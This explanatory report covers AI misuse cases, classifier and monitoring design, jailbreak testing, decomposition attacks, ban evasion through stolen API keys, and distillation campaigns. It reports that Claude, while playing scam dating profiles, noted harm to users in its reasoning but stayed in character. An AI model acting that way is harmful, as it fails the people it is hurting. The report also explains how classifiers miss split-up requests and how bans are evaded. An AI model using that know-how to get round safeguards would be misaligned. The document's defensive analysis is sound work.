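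The largest scam that Anthropic describes looked harmless in any single conversation. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps, and Claude played the person behind about three in four profiles. During two weeks in April 2026, over 4,700 of these characters talked to at least 25,000 people, who paid to continue the conversations. The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-playing app and didn't reveal the fraud. In a few conversations, Claude wrote in its reasoning that users were being harmed, some of them seriously ill or in distress, but it stayed in character. Anthropic doesn't estimate how much money the users lost.

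Scammers in Cambodia ran a fake dating agency aimed at young Indonesian men. OpenAI estimated from their messages that the scam had hundreds of victims a month and took in thousands of dollars a day. The company couldn't verify either figure, and scammers reporting to their bosses have reasons to exaggerate.

The published cases that come closest to catastrophic misuse involve weapons development. Besides the biological cases, Anthropic reports on six actors who used Claude for conventional weapons work. The most alarming was a group in northern Yemen that wanted to build a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a range of more than 2,000 kilometers and a family of other missiles. The group used Claude Code in place of software engineers to write the guidance programs. Safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but let others through. The group then test-fired a rocket, which apparently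 failed, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why.

Anthropic has no evidence that the group produced a working weapon. It banned the group's accounts, but by then the group had built simulation software that works without Claude. This is more serious than stolen mailboxes. The group already had hardware and expertise, and an unskilled person with the same ambition would have needed far more from the model than software.

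Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russian team that was developing a swarm of autonomous attack drones. The team's members had used eight of the accounts only for ordinary freelance work, which illustrates how hard such projects are to spot.

### Does AI assist the attackers or replace them?

In October 2025 OpenAI reviewed more than 40 networks it had disrupted and reported since February 2024. Its main finding was that abusers added AI to what they were already doing. They used it to write phishing emails in better English or Japanese, fix bugs in their programs and translate. The company found no new tactics and no sign that its models had given hackers abilities they couldn't have gotten elsewhere.

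One of OpenAI's cases involved a Russian-speaking malware developer. ChatGPT refused his openly malicious requests, so he asked for components with legitimate uses and probably assembled them himself. Another case involved Chinese-speaking phishers who discussed the finer points of encryption but protected their own traffic with a simple fixed key. OpenAI judged them competent but unsophisticated.

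Anthropic published its report on GTG-1002 the following month, and by September 2026 it was writing that AI had carried out or coordinated the attack in most of the operations it described. The two companies still agree about the methods. Anthropic also found that the attacks relied on familiar means such as stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched software. In its view, the change was in who did the work.

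The remaining disagreement has several possible explanations. The models improved in the months between the reports. The products also differ, since OpenAI's October cases involved people asking for text and code, whereas Claude Code can run commands by itself. Anthropic also warns that its 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones. Its sample of 832 accounts supports this, because malware development was ten times as common there as lateral movement. So OpenAI's description probably still fits the typical abuser, while Anthropic's fits a smaller group that matters more.

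OpenAI's 2026 reports can't settle the question because neither includes a hacking case like those Anthropic describes. The February report covers scams, influence operations and the targeting of individuals, and the June report covers only influence operations.

Anthropic goes further and claims, on weaker evidence, that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. One of its examples is a lone French-speaking activist who got into the systems of at least 14 organizations connected with European politics. He also built a search engine for looking up people affiliated with the movement he opposed and loaded it with tens of millions of stolen records. Another example is a group in Changsha, China, that included two undergraduates. It targeted about 50 organizations and found more than a dozen possible previously unknown flaws in network equipment in a single month.

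Those students were studying computing, however, and one had interned at a security company. The activist wrote his own scanning tools, though it isn't clear how much Claude helped. In these cases capable individuals did what would recently have taken a team, which is a large uplift, but the cases don't show that a person with no relevant training could do the same. The ShinyHunters affiliates who didn't understand their victims' systems are better evidence for Anthropic's claim, but they belonged to an established criminal trade with its own tools, buyers and methods of extortion.

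In each of these cases, Anthropic judged from the records how much faster or more widely the attacker had worked with Claude. It didn't measure uplift by experiment, and nobody knows how the same attacker would have done without Claude.

### How the cases came to light

Anthropic consistently reports how an investigation started only for its influence cases. Seven of the nine began with its own detection systems or inquiries. Another began with a tip about the Central African operation from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian mercenaries. OpenAI alerted Anthropic to the other, a campaign of fake grassroots posts in Kenya, after noticing a banned user returning to OpenAI's own service.

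Two outside tips in nine cases can't be used to estimate how much misuse Anthropic misses. Researchers found the Central African operation because it broadcast in public. Someone who privately asks a chatbot for help with a weapon leaves nothing for them to find, so if Anthropic's own systems miss him, probably nobody else will catch him. Anthropic reports that, apart from one instance of covert copying, none of these cases involved misuse of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. It credits Mythos's stronger safeguards with greatly reducing the model's ability to do harmful hacking. That may be right, but Anthropic could also have found so little misuse because it failed to detect some.

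Outsiders can check parts of the record. In July 2026 Microsoft published its own report on the hotel Wi-Fi attacks that Anthropic attributes to GTG-20006. OpenAI's Chinese phishing case overlaps with research by the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity, and someone had reportedly sent phishing messages from an e-mail address used to register one of the ChatGPT accounts. The FBI has warned the public about a scam that also appears among OpenAI's cases, in which fake lawyers offered to recover money for victims of earlier scams. The GTG-1002 case is harder to verify because Anthropic named no victims and published none of the technical traces that would let other defenders look for the group, although it published such traces for many of its later cases.

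The companies also decide which cases the public hears about, and severity isn't their only criterion. OpenAI devoted its June 2026 report to two campaigns that had reached almost nobody, on the grounds that they were about American AI infrastructure and, in one case, OpenAI itself. Exposing foreign propaganda is worthwhile, and OpenAI was open about how little effect the campaigns had, but it also had a commercial interest in showing that a foreign government was behind some of the criticism of data centers. The number of published cases of each kind of misuse therefore partly reflects what the companies wanted to discuss, not just how common that misuse is.

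The word "disrupted" also needs careful reading. In its weapons cases, Anthropic uses the word to mean that it banned every account it could link to the actor, "which shut down the whole operation". The Yemeni group had independent simulation software, which is hard to reconcile with that description. Whether a ban ends a project depends on how much the actor still needed from the model.

Anthropic caught some operations before they had much effect. It banned the builder of a commercial surveillance system for the Persian Gulf while the system was in a pilot stage, and there was no evidence that anyone had yet used its later stages against real people. It also stopped several propaganda networks before they found an audience. These operations took weeks or months to prepare, and much of that preparation took place in Claude. The hackers needed much less time. Anthropic's investigation of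 GTG-1002 lasted ten days, while the ShinyHunters affiliate who took over a company's cloud systems finished in about three hours.

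## How do misuse classifiers and monitoring work, and where do they fail?

Investigations are too slow to stop the fastest attackers, so AI companies also use automatic safeguards that work while the model is still answering. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025, after their tests had not ruled out that the models could help novices develop biological weapons. OpenAI added such safeguards to ChatGPT agent, which can operate a web browser, as a precaution, though it had no definitive evidence that the model could give this kind of help.

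### Four layers

The first layer is the model's own training to decline harmful requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of this layer with the company's other safeguards switched off. In one test, an automated attacker tries repeatedly, adjusting to the model's replies, and the model passes only if it withholds harmful help every time. Astra did better than earlier models, but even a small failure rate makes passing unlikely over many attempts. If attempts are independent, a model that resists 99% of them would resist 100 in a row only 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37).

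The second layer is a misuse classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that reads the prompt. Because it is separate, it may still catch an input that defeats the main model's training. Anthropic trains its classifier on AI-generated examples because real requests for help with mass-casualty weapons, unlike spam, are too rare to supply enough. The examples are based on a "constitution", a written set of rules about what to allow and what to block.

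The third layer checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) describe a gap in the company's older system, which used one classifier to read the prompt and another to read the answer. Some harmful answers look innocent without the question, so the researchers replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which reads each part of the answer together with the conversation that led to it.

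Usage monitoring is the fourth layer, and OpenAI connects it to the first. A safeguard called "safety context" combines warning signs from a user's separate conversations. OpenAI has also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. This is sensible, because a question about a toxin deserves more suspicion if the same person asked last week about poisoning a crowd.

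### Setting the threshold

A classifier scores each exchange by how likely it is to be harmful, and the company chooses the score at which the system intervenes. Lowering that threshold catches more dangerous requests but also blocks more harmless ones.

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, so the company also blocked questions that were almost certainly benign, as a safety margin. The system passes blocked requests to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, so people who wanted help understanding their symptoms or lab results often got their answers from that model. Anthropic says the alternative was to delay Fable 5 for everyone by weeks or months.

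In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to exempt benign uses in more detail, then retrained it. In the company's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model. Raising the threshold alone would also have made the classifier miss more dangerous requests, whereas better training can reduce both kinds of error. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research questions. But it gave no miss rate, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from more accurate classification and how much from a smaller safety margin. Fable 5 still doesn't answer professional questions in virology, toxicology or molecular design.

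Trained refusals involve the same trade-off. In cybersecurity coding tests, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Some newer models do well on both counts. According to Anthropic, Opus 5 responded harmlessly to most harmful requests and had one of the lowest rates of needless refusal among recent models. OpenAI claims that Astra handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. These results all come from the developers' own tests. OpenAI built its test set from difficult cases, so its error rates don't apply to ordinary use.

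A company can also change what its rules prohibit instead of adjusting the threshold. Opus 5's safeguards allow it to search source code for security flaws, which helps defenders, but still block it from searching compiled programs for them because attackers do this more often. Any such rule deliberately permits some dual-use work, in biology as well as in computer security.

### 120 plotters among 1.2 billion users

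Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when the people it is meant to find are rare. The numbers in this example are assumed. A service has 1.2 billion weekly users, and 120 of them are plotting a mass-casualty attack. A classifier detects 99% of the plotters and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It therefore flags about 119 plotters and 1.2 million harmless people. The chance that a flagged user is a plotter is:

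(0.99 × 120) ÷ (0.99 × 120 + 0.001 × 1,200,000,000) ≈ 119 ÷ 1,200,119 ≈ 1 in 10,000

The company can't report 1.2 million people to the police to stop 119. Reviewing them all would be difficult too. At ten minutes each, it would take 200,000 hours, or a week's work for 5,000 reviewers, and the classifier would produce new flags the following week.

Now suppose the company runs a second check on the flagged users, one that is just as accurate and whose mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. About 1,200 harmless users and 118 plotters remain, so roughly 1 in 11 of those still flagged is a plotter. Investigators could handle this many cases, and the second check wrongly clears only about one of the plotters the first check flagged.

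In practice, though, two checks are unlikely to be independent. Classifiers from the same company tend to be trained on the same rules and similar examples, and they process the same text. If a vaccine researcher's question triggers the first classifier, it will probably trigger the second. A human reviewer understands more but often reads the same conversation without knowing who the researcher is. If the second check wrongly confirmed 10% of the first check's false flags instead of 0.1%, 120,000 harmless users would still be flagged, and only about 1 in 1,000 of the remaining flagged users would be a plotter.

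Cunningham and colleagues found evidence of this problem when they compared classifiers on conversations in which testers had tried to defeat the safeguards. Two classifiers that read the text gave similar scores. A third, which analyzed the main model's internal activity, agreed with them less, and pairing it with a text classifier worked better than pairing the two text classifiers. A company can therefore make its classifiers more independent by basing them on different kinds of evidence. But all three classifiers in the study were trained on the same kind of examples, so they would probably still share some mistakes.

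The example requires both checks to flag a user, which suits bans and police referrals because a mistake can seriously harm an innocent person. A system can also act when either check flags a user. With the same accuracy and full independence, only one plotter in 10,000 would get past both checks, but about 0.2% of harmless users would be affected, double the share for a single check. This suits refusals, where a mistake usually just annoys the user. Shared mistakes weaken this arrangement too, because a request that gets past one check is more likely to get past the other.

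### What developers have measured

Anthropic's original constitutional classifiers, published in 2025, were hard to use widely because they refused 0.38% of traffic in the company's live product and added 23% to the computing cost. The 2026 work by Cunningham and colleagues was largely an attempt to reduce both the refusals and the added cost without making the safeguards easier to defeat.

Misuse monitoring mainly uses a cascade of classifiers. The first uses little compute and screens every exchange, then passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that uses more compute. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because a flag leads only to a second check.

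In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe. A language model produces thousands of internal numbers, called activations, for every token it processes. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm. It averages its scores over neighboring tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger it. The main model already computes the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one mid-sized open-weight model, the researchers calculated that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. When the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier also reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with nearly equal weight.

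The researchers tested each design by offering rewards to people who could get past it. The testers had to find a single method that would make the model answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A method counted as a high-risk failure if more than five of the answers it produced had at least half the relevant detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk failures per million attempts | Live traffic refused |
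|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the reduction in compute. Over a month on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the final system's probe passed only about 5.5% of traffic to the more compute-intensive classifier.

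The gain in protection is less certain because the estimate is based on very few failures. Testers found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the older design and one in 198,000 against the final system. At the older rate, the final test would be expected to produce about four failures, with about a 12% chance of producing one or none. The researchers also changed the rewards and questions partway through the series.

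The drop in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% overstates how much the new design helped. Rebuilt with newer models, the older design refused only 0.073% of requests, so the final system refused about a third fewer. Some of the refused requests were presumably dangerous, which makes the false-positive rate lower still. But the percentages count requests, not people. If refusals were random, a harmless user who sent 100 requests would have about a 5% chance of at least one refusal. In practice, a few biologists and chemists are probably refused often, while most users never are.

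In more than 1,700 hours of work, no tester found a method that got all eight answers from the final system at the required level of detail. Experts outside the reward program found such methods for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. The testers' failure is therefore good evidence that an unskilled individual would struggle, but much weaker evidence that a well-resourced team would.

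None of these figures measures what share of real plotters the system would catch. The 99% in the example was an assumption, and a developer can't measure the real rate from live traffic without knowing which harmful requests its safeguards missed.

### What outsiders found

Protection varies widely between companies. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organization FAR.AI, tested flagship models from four developers. The researchers prepared 1,500 attacks and 360 harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. They called an attack universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of these fields. They found no universal attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol but many on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. The estimated cost of finding one varied more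 than a hundredfold between models.

Protection also varied by field. Grok 4.5 resisted every attack in biology, where testers had found ten universal attacks on its predecessor, but it did no better than its predecessor in the other fields. A good result for biological weapons therefore doesn't show that a model is protected against misuse for chemical weapons or hacking.

The test used only attacks prepared in advance that did not adapt to the model's replies, so the two models that passed might still fail against someone more persistent. Timm and colleagues call their standard a minimum for that reason. The counts for the two models that failed are probably too low, because the automated graders missed about 24% of the successful attacks that human reviewers identified and wrongly counted only about 2% of the unsuccessful ones as successful. The test also measured only whether a model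 gave harmful help, not whether the company would have noticed the account afterward and banned it.

The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) draws on more than a dozen conversations in which biosecurity experts obtained dangerous answers from leading chatbots. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist whom an AI company had hired to test its product, said the chatbot had answered questions he hadn't thought to ask. The company added safeguards after his test, but he considered them insufficient.

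Anthropic, OpenAI and Google replied that the conversations weren't detailed enough to enable someone to cause harm. Google added that its newest models no longer answer the more serious requests. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said that plausible-sounding text is different from what a person would need to act. She also said the company had set its thresholds for biology aggressively, "accepting some over-refusal".

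The New York Times showed the conversations to seven specialists in virology and biosecurity. One thought some of the material could help skilled biologists refine a plan, and another called some suggestions realistic. Other scientists stressed that making a virus takes practical experience that a chatbot can't supply. The people who obtained the answers were experts, who know what to ask and can recognize a useful reply. Their conversations show that the safeguards failed, but they are better evidence of what a skilled group might get from a chatbot than of what a novice could do with it.

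### When no single message is harmful

A classifier that judges messages one at a time can't detect a plan that no single message reveals. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) gives the example of people who apply for remote jobs under false identities. They ask a model for a cover letter and later for help with interview questions. Honest applicants ask for the same things, so a threshold low enough to stop the fraud would also block them. Detecting the fraud requires looking at the requests together.

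The researchers needed questions that protected models would refuse and weak models couldn't answer. An AI model wrote 4,800 candidates based on an existing test of dangerous knowledge. The researchers kept the 4,042 for which several strong models agreed on the answer, and of those, the 1,227 that Claude models refused. After they removed the questions that weak models could answer, 50 biology questions and some cybersecurity questions remained.

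They defined uplift as a difference between two success rates:

uplift = success with the protected model − success with a weak, unprotected model

The weak model did little better than guessing. When asked directly, GPT-5 refused almost everything and answered only 1.3% of the biology questions correctly. A simulated attacker that broke each question into harmless-looking parts got the right answer about half the time. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same method raised the share of correct answers from 3% to 46%. These were multiple-choice questions, so the results show that an attacker could get forbidden knowledge from the models, but not that anyone could have built a weapon with it.

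The researchers then tested whether a classifier could tell these fragments from fragments of similar questions that models are willing to answer. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Llama Guard 3, a publicly available safety classifier, scored 0.60 on the fragments. Training it on examples of the same kind raised its score to 0.76. That is still poor, and real defenders would rarely have such well-matched examples to train on.

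Brown and colleagues therefore had the monitor track each user across sessions. It scores every prompt and keeps the user's 30 most suspicious. A model then reads these together and decides whether the user looks dangerous, rather than judging each message alone. Keeping only the latest prompts would be simpler but would lose older warning signs. A long project could make a user easier to catch, because it gives the monitor more prompts to connect.

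Memory raised the AUC of the trained Llama Guard only from 0.76 to 0.79. A larger model improved from 0.71 to 0.86, probably because it better recognized how the prompts fitted together. But false positives rose considerably when harmful requests made up only a small part of a user's history, as they might well for someone who also uses the chatbot for work or school.

An AUC of 0.86 means that the monitor scores a harmless user as more suspicious than a harmful one in about one pair out of seven. No company could search 1.2 billion people with a tool like that. But the harmless users in this test were also asking about sensitive biology, so they were much harder to tell from attackers than most of the public would be. The test is closer to finding a plotter among biologists, which a company would still have to do after ruling out everyone else.

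### How early should a monitor react?

A monitor is of limited use if it detects a harmful plan only after the model has finished helping. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) measured the timing of detection as well as its accuracy. They built about 6,200 artificial transcripts of AI agents, models that use tools such as e-mail to carry out tasks. In some transcripts, the user had split a harmful project into innocent-looking requests. In others, the harmful instruction came from a source other than the user, such as an e-mail the agent read, which is a different problem from misuse by the user.

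For each harmful transcript, the researchers marked a "harm window" from when the agent first commits to something harmful until it carries out the overall goal. At message 25 of one transcript, the agent commits to sending a fraudulent e-mail, and at message 68 it sends the stolen passwords to the attacker. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls within the window. The researchers tested 17 kinds of monitor and allowed each to flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

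Most of the monitors distinguished harmful from harmless projects well. With one of the models tested, a monitor that read only the agent's current message caught 78% of the split projects, and one that read the whole conversation caught 96%. The monitors were much worse at timing their flags. Even those told to judge the agent's actions, rather than how harmful the conversation sounded, raised their first flag inside the window in only 33 to 50% of cases.

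Nearly all the mistimed flags came too early. Early flags are a nuisance for a business whose agent keeps getting interrupted, but a trust-and-safety team might welcome an early warning about a mass-casualty plot. The value of the warning depends on what triggered it. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early flags and found that many concerned preparatory steps, while one came before anything harmful had appeared.

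Most of the action-based monitors also flagged 28 to 48% of the transcripts in which the agent refused as soon as the project turned harmful. The researchers count these as false positives because the agent did nothing wrong. An investigator might disagree, since the user still asked for something harmful, and a refused request can be a valuable lead. Either way, someone would have to review the extra flags.

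These catch rates can't simply replace the 99% in the base-rate example. A monitor that flagged 10% of harmless users would flag 120 million of 1.2 billion people, a hundred times as many as the classifier in that example. The transcripts are also synthetic, and a single AI model wrote all the agents' messages. Pramod and colleagues warn that good results on their benchmark are not evidence of robustness to an intentional adversary, the kind of user who matters for catastrophic misuse.

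Both benchmarks also give the monitor a complete record of the project. Brown and colleagues assume that the company can trace every request to the same user, even across separate sessions. That assumption fails if a group spreads its work across several accounts. It also fails if someone returns under a new name after a ban, because the monitor starts with an empty history.

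## Does a ban keep a determined user out?

A ban cuts off the user's access to the account and anything stored in it. The company may also block the payment method and any linked accounts. But the user keeps the answers he copied and the skills he gained, and he can still use other companies' models.

Some banned users soon return. The attacker in the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada had a second ChatGPT account, and a biological research platform that Anthropic had banned returned within days. To keep such users out, a company has to recognize them under a new name.

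### Linking a new account to an old one

Investigators check whether a new account shares details with banned ones, such as payment information, devices, network connections or the wording of requests. One match proves little, because students share a university network and families share credit cards. Several matches are more convincing, especially if they are unusual. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that the accounts Anthropic attributed to the Chinese technology company Alibaba all sent the same fixed prompt, which ordinary customers would have no reason to use.

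As with classifiers, acting on weaker signals catches more banned users but also shuts out more innocent ones. Anthropic can postpone the decision by demanding proof of identity when an account shows signs of unauthorized resale or of use from an excluded country. It bans accounts that don't provide that proof.

Anthropic also tries to attribute suspicious accounts to a specific organization so that it can act against all of them together. Banning the first account immediately could warn the people behind the others, but the model may keep helping them while investigators wait. A week's delay, which matters little if a competitor is copying the model, could matter a great deal if someone is building a weapon.

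### The companies that copied Claude

The best measurements of ban evasion come from Anthropic's attempts to keep rival developers from distilling Claude. Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models, but Anthropic forbids competitors to do it with Claude and doesn't offer Claude in China. Anthropic says seven Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to do it anyway in 2026. The table gives its figures for five of them.

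| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May–July | over 151 million | more than 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May–July | over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | not given |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | more than 1,500 |

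Alibaba's case is the clearest test of a ban. Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, and Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used the answers to help train three versions of its Qwen models. Anthropic's own experiments suggest that a developer can improve a model considerably with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. So even if the bans reduced the copying, they probably came too late to prevent most of the benefit.

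Public accusations didn't end the campaigns either. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third developer, MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts. All three appear again in the September report. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* (2026) attributes more than 150,000 of the February exchanges to DeepSeek and 3.4 million to Moonshot. Both numbers were far higher by September. The increase doesn't prove that the copying grew, because Anthropic may have become better at finding the traffic.

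The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft* reports that in a June letter to two US senators, Anthropic accused Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. This period overlaps with the one in the September report, so the two totals can't be added. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges took place in May and June, the September total includes at least 122 million others. Either these happened after 5 June, and the bans failed to stop a campaign Anthropic already knew about, or Anthropic hadn't yet attributed them to Alibaba when it wrote the letter, and had identified less than a fifth of the traffic it would eventually count.

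Some copying doesn't require an account. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese developer, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Bans can't directly stop a buyer like this, although they may reduce what the vendors have to sell.

### How reliable are the attributions?

All these figures come from Anthropic, and the companies have admitted nothing. NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* reports that Moonshot declined to comment and that DeepSeek and Xiaomi didn't respond outside normal business hours. China's Commerce Ministry had recently said there was "no factual or legal basis" for accusing Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation. Alibaba hadn't responded to China's Global Times when the newspaper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen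 and Zhang, 2026), an article on the June letter. The article quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of the research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic named as another offender in September. Tian said that distillation was common throughout the industry and that the accusation against Alibaba was meant to hold China back. Distillation is common, but that doesn't answer the charge that Alibaba used thousands of fraudulent accounts.

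Anthropic has interests of its own. It used the June letter to ask Congress for tighter chip export controls and penalties for developers that copy American models, and it is preparing to sell shares to the public. But others have made accusations too. In an alert on 8 September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency named six Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports that OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. The agencies may have relied partly on the companies' evidence, so their alert isn't fully independent confirmation. It is more certain that someone copied Claude on a large scale than that Anthropic has attributed every exchange to the right company.

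### Why a small weapons project is harder to see

At its peak, the Alibaba campaign produced nearly three million exchanges a day. Across 3,500 accounts, that is about 860 per account, or one every 100 seconds around the clock. Few people use a chatbot that much, so the volume alone would have attracted attention.

Moonshot's accounts were less conspicuous. According to Anthropic, the company secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and showed the customers Claude's answers. Spread evenly over 5,380 accounts, that is fewer than six requests per account per day, which is less than many ordinary users send. Investigators could find this campaign only because thousands of accounts had something in common.

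Someone planning an attack may produce neither kind of evidence. Suppose a small group needs answers to 500 questions. Alibaba's campaign sent that many in about 15 seconds at its peak. The group could ask them all from a single account, either over several months or in one afternoon. If the company banned that account, the group would need only one replacement, and investigators would have only two accounts to compare.

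A user may get what they need before a ban arrives. In one of Anthropic's biological cases, a reseller was serving more than a dozen unrelated customers through one Claude account, and one of them had Claude draft a whole grant application for dual-use virus research in about an hour. NDTV's *Anthropic Says China, Iran Among Countries That Have Used AI* notes that Anthropic doesn't claim any of the scientists in its biological cases intended harm. But a malicious user could work just as quickly, and a ban the next day would stop only later requests.

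In one respect, though, a weapons project is easier to detect. Most requests in the copying campaigns were for help with programming and reasoning, which millions of honest customers also want. Questions about a mass-casualty weapon are rare, and a classifier may recognize one from its content, without any information about the account. This helps less against a skilled group, whose questions may look like those of honest researchers.

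### Three weeks on a stolen key

Companies' software uses an API key to connect to a model. The key is a secret code that identifies which customer the provider should charge, and anyone who steals it can use the model as that customer. The ShinyHunters affiliates stole several keys while breaking into companies, and Anthropic reports that they used one for about three weeks. In that time they broke into a French retail chain, continued an attack on a nonprofit organization and probed an identity service. One affiliate also kept working on a shop for stolen payment cards.

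The French-speaking activist who attacked European political organizations ran his campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. He had no state or large company behind him, so organizations like Alibaba aren't the only users who can keep access for a long time under someone else's name.

A stolen key lets a thief use computing time at the owner's expense and makes the thief's requests appear to come from the owner. Most defenses tied to an account then apply to the wrong person. Any identity check the provider ran was on the owner. A monitor that combines warning signs from an account's history becomes less reliable because the history mixes the thief's requests with the owner's. Banning the account cuts off an innocent company, while the thief can move to another stolen key.

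Canceling the stolen key is a better response because the owner can get a new one and keep the account. But someone first has to notice the theft. The owner might see an unexpected bill or unfamiliar activity, and the provider might see that someone has started using a retailer's key to make hacking tools. Classifiers can still screen the thief's requests, whoever owns the account. A thief using a biology company's key might be harder to detect, since the company's employees would ask similar questions.

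Moonshot also separated users from accounts by forwarding its customers' requests to Claude. One customer, who Anthropic believes was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded footage from hundreds of surveillance cameras and asked whether a particular person was behaving abnormally. He thought he was using Moonshot's Kimi model, and he had no Claude account for Anthropic to ban.

Stolen keys don't give access to every model. Another criminal group broke into a company that supplies AI services, took its keys and then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. The group wanted a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released and tried more than a dozen ways to get it. Anthropic says they all failed. A company therefore has a better chance of protecting a model if few customers' keys give access to it.

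### The case for bans

A banned user still has to spend time and money to return. The owner of a large network may barely notice the price of a replacement account, but someone with little money who gets banned every few days might give up. An unskilled individual seems most likely to do so, though ban totals can't confirm this.

Bans can also interrupt a project. The user may lose saved conversations and have to explain the work again. If the work is dangerous, explaining it again gives the classifiers another chance to catch him. Users who keep their own records lose less. The hacking group in Changsha saved its target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions between sessions. If it kept these records on its own machines, it could probably have resumed its work from a new account.

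Returning users also give investigators new evidence. Some of the accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which showed that the three companies used some of the same reseller networks. OpenAI's discovery of a banned user led Anthropic to a propaganda campaign in Kenya. Such evidence is useful only if someone recognizes the returning user.

Zhipu's case suggests that bans work better alongside safeguards that apply to every account. Such safeguards in Claude Fable made Zhipu's attempts to copy the model's hacking abilities less productive, and Zhipu gave up on copying them. Its employees then switched to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they considered those models' safeguards weaker. Fable's safeguards therefore diverted the project to other models but didn't stop it.

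Anthropic's experiments indicate that a copied model can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even if the exchanges collected to make it contain little about those subjects. Claude's safeguards don't carry over to the copy. If a ban fails to stop the copying, people can later get similar help from the copy, and the original company may have no account to ban.

### Turning delay into an estimate of risk

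A ban that only delays someone can still prevent an attack if that person loses patience. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate how much such delays help. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated limit, and this one concerns a hypothetical company whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm.

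The company first pays testers to get harmful answers from the protected model and records how long each answer takes them. It doesn't ban them, because constant bans would leave them little time to test the other safeguards. Instead, it tells them when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their recorded time. A second team determines the size of the penalty by trying to regain access after a ban. Experts then adjust the result for illegal methods that the testers can't use.

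The company combines these delays with estimates of how often people attempt an attack and how long they persist. The formula for annual risk is:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

*a* is the number of attempts a year, and *D* is the expected damage from a successful one. *p(t)* is the chance that someone succeeds after investing time *t*, and *f(t)* describes how much time different people are willing to invest. The integral averages the chance of success over all these people. Safeguards and bans change *p(t)* because a plotter has to spend extra time to get the same help. The company calculates *R* for a world with its protected model and for a world without it, and the difference is the uplift.

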